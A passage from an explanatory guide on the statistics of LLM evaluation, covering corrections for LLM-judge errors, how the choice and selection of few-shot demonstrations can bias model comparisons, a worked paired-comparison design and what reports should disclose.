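| 80% | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
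| 60% | 0.2 | 18.2 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

With a very good judge, all three methods beat the human labels alone. With a judge that is right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen is almost useless, while PPI++ gives the judge little weight and does about as well as the human labels alone. Labelling more replies with the judge would not help much, because most of the error comes from the small human sample.

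In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, the balanced judge that made 82 errors has a J of only 0.17. Even with unlimited judged answers, the Rogan-Gladen estimate based on those 200 human labels would have a 95% interval of about ±40 points, compared with ±7 points for an estimate from the human labels alone.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the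 judges' labels don't seem to have made the estimates any more precise.

Small human samples can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue came from only three human-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labelling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which may have biased their labels toward it; hiding the verdict avoids this.

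### Do the judge's error rates transfer?

Both corrections are safest when the human-labelled sample comes from the replies the evaluator wants to score. But labelling a new sample for every chatbot is a lot of work, so reusing an old one is tempting.

Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan-Gladen can still work in this case. Suppose a second chatbot really refuses 90% of the requests and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge marks 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of its replies as refusals. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.84 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 90%, which is correct. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 6 points and gives 78%, which is too low because the balance between false refusals and missed ones has changed.

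But a judge's error rates may differ between the human-labelled sample and the other items it labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, used the Rogan-Gladen correction with a good judge (sensitivity 0.87, specificity 0.97) to estimate how often two reviewers' points were similar. The human-labelled sample had no pairs from two human reviewers, so the paper had to assume the same error rates for those pairs, which it calls plausible but untested.

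Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly such an assumption can fail. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at assessing Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09). These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

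| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one human-labelled sample for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a separate sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate sample for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing one sample made the error worse, and the interval was narrow even though the sign was wrong. PPI++ got the sign right but overestimated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between models. This check needs some human labels for every model, which reduces the saving from sharing a sample. It can also miss errors. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, J did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9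 points behind.

Changing the judge's demonstrations can also change its error rates. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, going from two to three Yes labels in the demonstrations raised the judge's sensitivity on NExT-QA from 63% to 94% and lowered its specificity from 54% to 24%. An evaluator who edits the judge's prompt can reuse the human labels, but has to run the new prompt on the labelled sample and recalculate the correction.

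## How can the choice of demonstrations bias a comparison between models?

The choice of demonstrations can put one model several points ahead of another when neither is better at the task. This can happen if an evaluator takes demonstrations from the test set, reports the best score from several sets of demonstrations, or builds the prompt from one model's mistakes. The evaluator can avoid most of the problem by drawing several sets of demonstrations from separate data and giving both models the same sets.

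### Demonstrations taken from the test set

Suppose model A classifies 160 of 200 test replies correctly, or 80%. The evaluator moves eight of the replies that A got wrong into the prompt and drops them from the test. If A answers everything else as before, it still gets 160 right, but now out of 192, so its score rises to 83.3%. In general, dropping m errors from a test of N questions raises a score s by

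s × m / (N − m)

which here is 0.8 × 8/192, or 3.3 points.

Model B also got 160 right, but its errors are independent of A's. It would have been right on about 80% of the eight dropped replies, so its score stays at about 80%. The models were tied and are now 3.3 points apart. Dropping eight of each model's errors would restore the tie, but the models would then be scored on different sets of replies.

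Leaving the eight replies in the test doesn't help, because both models can copy the labels from the prompt. A could gain eight correct answers and reach 84%, while B, which already had most of them right, would reach only about 80.8%.

The effect shrinks as the test grows. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, dropping five errors would add less than 0.03 points to a score of 80%. On a small test, it can change a ranking, and so can any other method that chooses test items by one model's errors. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test sets to make them hard for a chosen model and found that this could distort the ranking of other models. After filtering, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on two of the datasets, so a few answers could change a model's rank.

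### The best of several draws

Demonstrations from a separate pool can still inflate a score if the evaluator tries several sets and keeps the one with the best test result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the winning prompt is often one that happened to suit the particular test items, and that this effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, occurs even when no one trains a model.

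Suppose that several sets of demonstrations are equally good and that their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are normally distributed and independent, the best one will exceed the true accuracy by these amounts on average:

| Draws tried | In standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
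| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

An evaluator who tries ten draws of demonstrations on a favoured model and one on its rival gives the favoured model a lead of about three points.

Real sets of demonstrations are not equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this by splitting the spread between candidates into real differences, with variance s², and independent measurement noise, with variance e². The share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that should hold up on new questions is

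s² / (s² + e²)

If the two variances are equal, about half of the three points is real.

Giving both models ten draws only partly removes the bias, because picking the best set of demonstrations helps the model whose scores vary more. In *Order Matters*, the standard deviation between sets was 3.93 points for Llama 3 8B and 1.55 for Qwen2.5-7B. Picking the best of ten would add about 6.1 points to Llama's average and 2.4 to Qwen's.

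Hu and Tang measured the inflation in a more extreme setting. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These loops made many choices on the same questions, so choosing once among ten draws should inflate the score less. But the gains measured for MIPROv2, a program that searches for instructions and demonstrations together, were also up to 7 points too high when it had 16 validation questions.

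Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, report a smaller effect on larger tests. They searched for better prompts for 11 open models on questions from MMLU-Pro. For mathematics with random search, the best prompt scored on average 3.06 points above their reference value on the questions used to choose it. Most of this gap probably reflects real differences between prompts, because the reference is close to a plain average over the shortlisted prompts, and the best prompt can be better than average. When they chose the prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, it still scored 2.25 points above the reference, which leaves about 0.8 points for luck. The same calculation gives 0.7 to 0.9 points for every combination of subject and search method they tried.

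Published scores may contain this kind of bias without anyone intending it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, and found that most reported scores were above the median score across plausible prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking", but notes that a developer may simply have reported the prompt that worked best during development.

### Can an evaluator find the best prompt?

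Choosing demonstrations on separate validation data keeps the choice from inflating the test score, but it requires extra labels. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* distinguishes "tuned" few-shot learning, where a researcher chooses the prompt with a large validation set, from "true" few-shot learning, where the few available examples must also be used to choose the prompt. It argues that anyone with hundreds of validation labels could have trained a model on them. A fair comparison for a tuned few-shot result is therefore a method that used the same total number of labels.

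The paper tested nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families on 41 kinds of factual question, with five labelled examples and about 12 wordings for each kind. Choosing a wording by cross-validation on the five examples closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. Cross-validation found the best wording for the largest GPT-3 model 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help.

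The way a prompt is chosen can easily reverse a comparison between models. A smaller model with a prompt chosen on held-out data often beat a larger model whose prompt was chosen using the five examples alone. The winner's curse probably inflates the gap of 5 to 7 points between the two methods a little, because the paper seems to have picked the best wording by its accuracy on the same test examples it used for the score.

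A few hundred labels may still be too few to identify the best prompt. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 zero-shot prompts on five random subsets of each benchmark. They then compared the rankings from every pair of subsets. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical:

| Model | Benchmark | Rank correlation, 50 questions | Rank correlation, 200 questions | Pairs with the same best prompt, 200 questions |
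|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.88 | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.91 | 20% |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | 0.48 | 0.82 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.56 | 0.86 | 10% |

With 200 questions, the rankings were fairly similar overall but seldom had the same prompt at the top. Du and colleagues found that the rankings changed mostly among prompts with similar scores, while bad prompts scored poorly on every subset. Picking the wrong one of several nearly equal prompts loses little accuracy, so the main danger is reporting the winner's score or treating its win as a finding.

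They propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average score minus a penalty for how much the score varies. In their results, this beat choosing by the average in 6 of 18 cases, lost in 4 and tied in 8, so it offers no clear advantage. They did not test prompts with demonstrations, but the same instability seems likely there, since an evaluator who draws many sets of demonstrations from one pool will also have many with nearly equal scores to choose from.

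### Whose mistakes guide the selection

Demonstrations chosen from one model's mistakes address that model's weaknesses. Suppose that 10% of the replies in a refusal test apologise and then comply, like item D, and another 10% make a counter-offer, like item C. Model A gets only 40% of the apologies right, model B gets only 40% of the counter-offers right, and both get 90% of everything else. Each therefore scores 85%. If demonstrations of the difficult kind raise a model's accuracy on it to 90% and change nothing else, the scores are:

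| Source of the demonstrations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no effect on either weakness | 85% | 85% |
| A's mistakes | 90% | 85% |
| B's mistakes | 85% | 90% |
| Both models' mistakes | 90% | 90% |

When demonstrations are based on models' mistakes, the evaluator's choice of which model's mistakes to collect can determine which model scores best. This can happen by accident if someone develops the prompt on one model, looks at where it goes wrong, and then uses the finished prompt on several others.

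The bias does not necessarily favour the model that supplied the mistakes. A prompt full of hard cases can lower accuracy on ordinary questions, as Qiu and colleagues found with edited film reviews. Some models are more sensitive to this than others.

Most of the evidence that prompts suit particular models comes from studies of wording and format. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites several such studies. In one, models' rankings of the same prompts agreed only weakly (0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1). In another, the best templates did not carry over even within a model family. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* found that prompts chosen by test accuracy carried over reasonably well between models of similar size.

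On familiar tasks, changing the demonstrations may have little effect on rankings. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced the usual demonstrations on multiple-choice questions with trivial ones or ones from other subjects. Scores changed slightly, but the models' rankings did not change drastically. Small changes to the instructions also had little effect, and the new rankings had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the original ones. Models with similar scores can still swap places when the correlation is that high, so these results are stronger evidence for the reliability of a leaderboard as a whole than for the order of two models with close scores.

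An evaluator who wants hard cases in a shared prompt can check the labels and then take an equal number of mistakes from each model in the comparison. The evaluator could also use mistakes from a model outside the comparison, but that model may share more errors with one of the compared models than with the other. A cleaner method is to ignore the models' answers and pick cases where the labelling instructions are unclear, such as item D.

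### Shared or tailored demonstrations

One of two reasonable ways to compare models fairly is to give every model the same demonstrations, as HELM and OLMES do. This shows which model does better with a particular prompt or, if the comparison is repeated with several random draws, which does better with typical demonstrations. It suits someone who will use the same prompt whichever model they pick.

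The other approach is to search for the best demonstrations for each model with the same budget. This compares how well the models do after the same effort to find a good prompt. Zhang and colleagues define the quantity to estimate as the average accuracy of the whole procedure, including the search, on new questions. This figure is more useful to someone who will tune the prompt before using the model. EdgeLM, which shows each model its own mistakes, fits this approach if every model gets the same pool and the same number of demonstrations.

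An evaluator who gives each model an equal search budget has to choose what to limit, such as tokens or trials, and state the choice. Zhang and colleagues limited the number of tokens, from 500,000 to 6.5 million per search. If a model writes long answers, the search tries fewer candidate prompts under a token limit than under a trial limit.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared HELM's shared zero-shot prompt with the best of several prompting methods for each model, using six models and seven benchmarks. Two of the methods searched for up to three demonstrations, with 16 and 13 trials, on data separate from the test data. Using each model's best method raised scores by 6 points on average and changed the ranking on five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt but trailed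 it by 78.4% to 80.6% with the best prompts.

These results are weaker evidence for tailoring than they look. Most of the gain came from asking the models to reason step by step, which raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. Also searching for demonstrations and instructions raised it only to 66.3%. On MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already led by 79.7% to 76.2% when both models were given the same request to reason and no demonstrations. HELM's prompt had lowered the scores of models that don't reason unless asked, and a better shared prompt was enough to correct this. Aali and colleagues also picked each model's best method by its test score, which slightly inflates their best-prompt figures through the winner's curse.

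### A design for two models

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two refusal classifiers and has 1,500 labelled replies. A sound comparison could go like this:

1. Split the replies at random into a pool of 300, a validation set of 200 and a test set of 1,000. Remove near-duplicates that fall into different sets.
2. Use the validation set to settle the instructions and the scoring code, trying every version on both models.
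3. Draw five sets of eight demonstrations from the pool, with four refusals in each, and fix their order.
4. Run both models on all the test replies with each of the five sets, and once with no demonstrations.
5. For each reply and each set, subtract B's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from A's. Average these differences.

This takes 12,000 model calls. The invented results below show accuracy in percent:

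| Demonstrations | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 78.9 | 1.3 |
| Set 1 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 3.0 |
| Set 2 | 81.5 | 79.2 | 2.3 |
| Set 3 | 86.1 | 81.6 | 4.5 |
| Set 4 | 83.2 | 81.7 | 1.5 |
| Set 5 | 85.2 | 81.5 | 3.7 |
| Average of the five sets | 84.0 | 81.0 | 3.0 |

Subtracting reply by reply matters because models tend to find the same replies hard. If A alone is right on a share b of the replies and B alone on a share c, the standard error of the difference is

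√((b + c − (b − c)²) / N)

Suppose that with set 1, only A is right on 8% of the replies and only B is right on 5%. The standard error is then 1.1 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different tests gives a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval from −0.3 to 6.3, which would leave it unclear whether A is better.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models score near 50%, their scores have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, or by about 8 points for a paired test. Averaging over repeated answers to each question reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

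Sharing the demonstrations has a similar benefit. In the table, set 2 lowers both scores, so it affects the difference less. The standard deviation of the five differences is 1.2 points, whereas it would be about 2.1 if each model had its own independently drawn sets. Averaging over five sets reduces the 1.2 to a standard error of 0.5. If the replies contribute a standard error of 1.0 after averaging over the sets, the total is √(1.0² + 0.5²), or 1.1 points. A's lead is then 3.0 points, give or take 2.2. Generalised linear mixed models are a more elaborate alternative that can estimate several sources of variation together. NIST has demonstrated them on 22 models and three benchmarks.

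An evaluator who used only one set of demonstrations could have reported a lead of between 1.5 and 4.5 points. Reporting each model's score on its best set would give 86.1% against 81.7%, a lead of 4.4 points.

Relative to the zero-shot row, A gains 3.8 points from demonstrations and B gains 2.1, so more than half of A's lead appears only when the prompt contains demonstrations. Concluding that A learns better from examples would require a separate paired interval for the 1.7-point difference in gains.

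If the evaluator also wants the tailored comparison, they can try, say, 16 demonstration sets from the pool with each model on the 200 validation replies, then run each model's best-scoring set once on the test. Only the test score counts, because the winning set's validation score is inflated. The test also has to be large. Hu and Tang found that measuring a gain on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

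### What a report has to disclose

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* asks researchers to report every prompt they considered and to count all the labels they used in making choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record discarded settings, with the reasons, and to keep full logs. For a comparison that uses demonstrations, others will need at least the following to repeat it:

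- the full text of each prompt, with the demonstrations in order, or the pool, the selection code and the random seed
- how the evaluator split the data and removed duplicates
- who or what labelled the demonstrations and the test items, and any checks on those labels
- how many sets the evaluator tried on each model, on which data, and what rule picked the final ones
- which model's errors, if any, influenced the choice
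- the number of labelled examples used for choosing, in addition to those in the prompt
- the score for every set and for the zero-shot prompt, with the number of times each model ran on the test
- the exact model versions, the provider, the settings for reasoning and sampling, and the scoring code, including any judge's prompt
- each model's result on every test item, so that others can calculate paired differences

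Demonstrations copied from earlier work also need an account of how they were chosen. If an earlier team chose them because they produced high scores on the same benchmark, a model the team used to make that choice may have an advantage over newer models in the new comparison.
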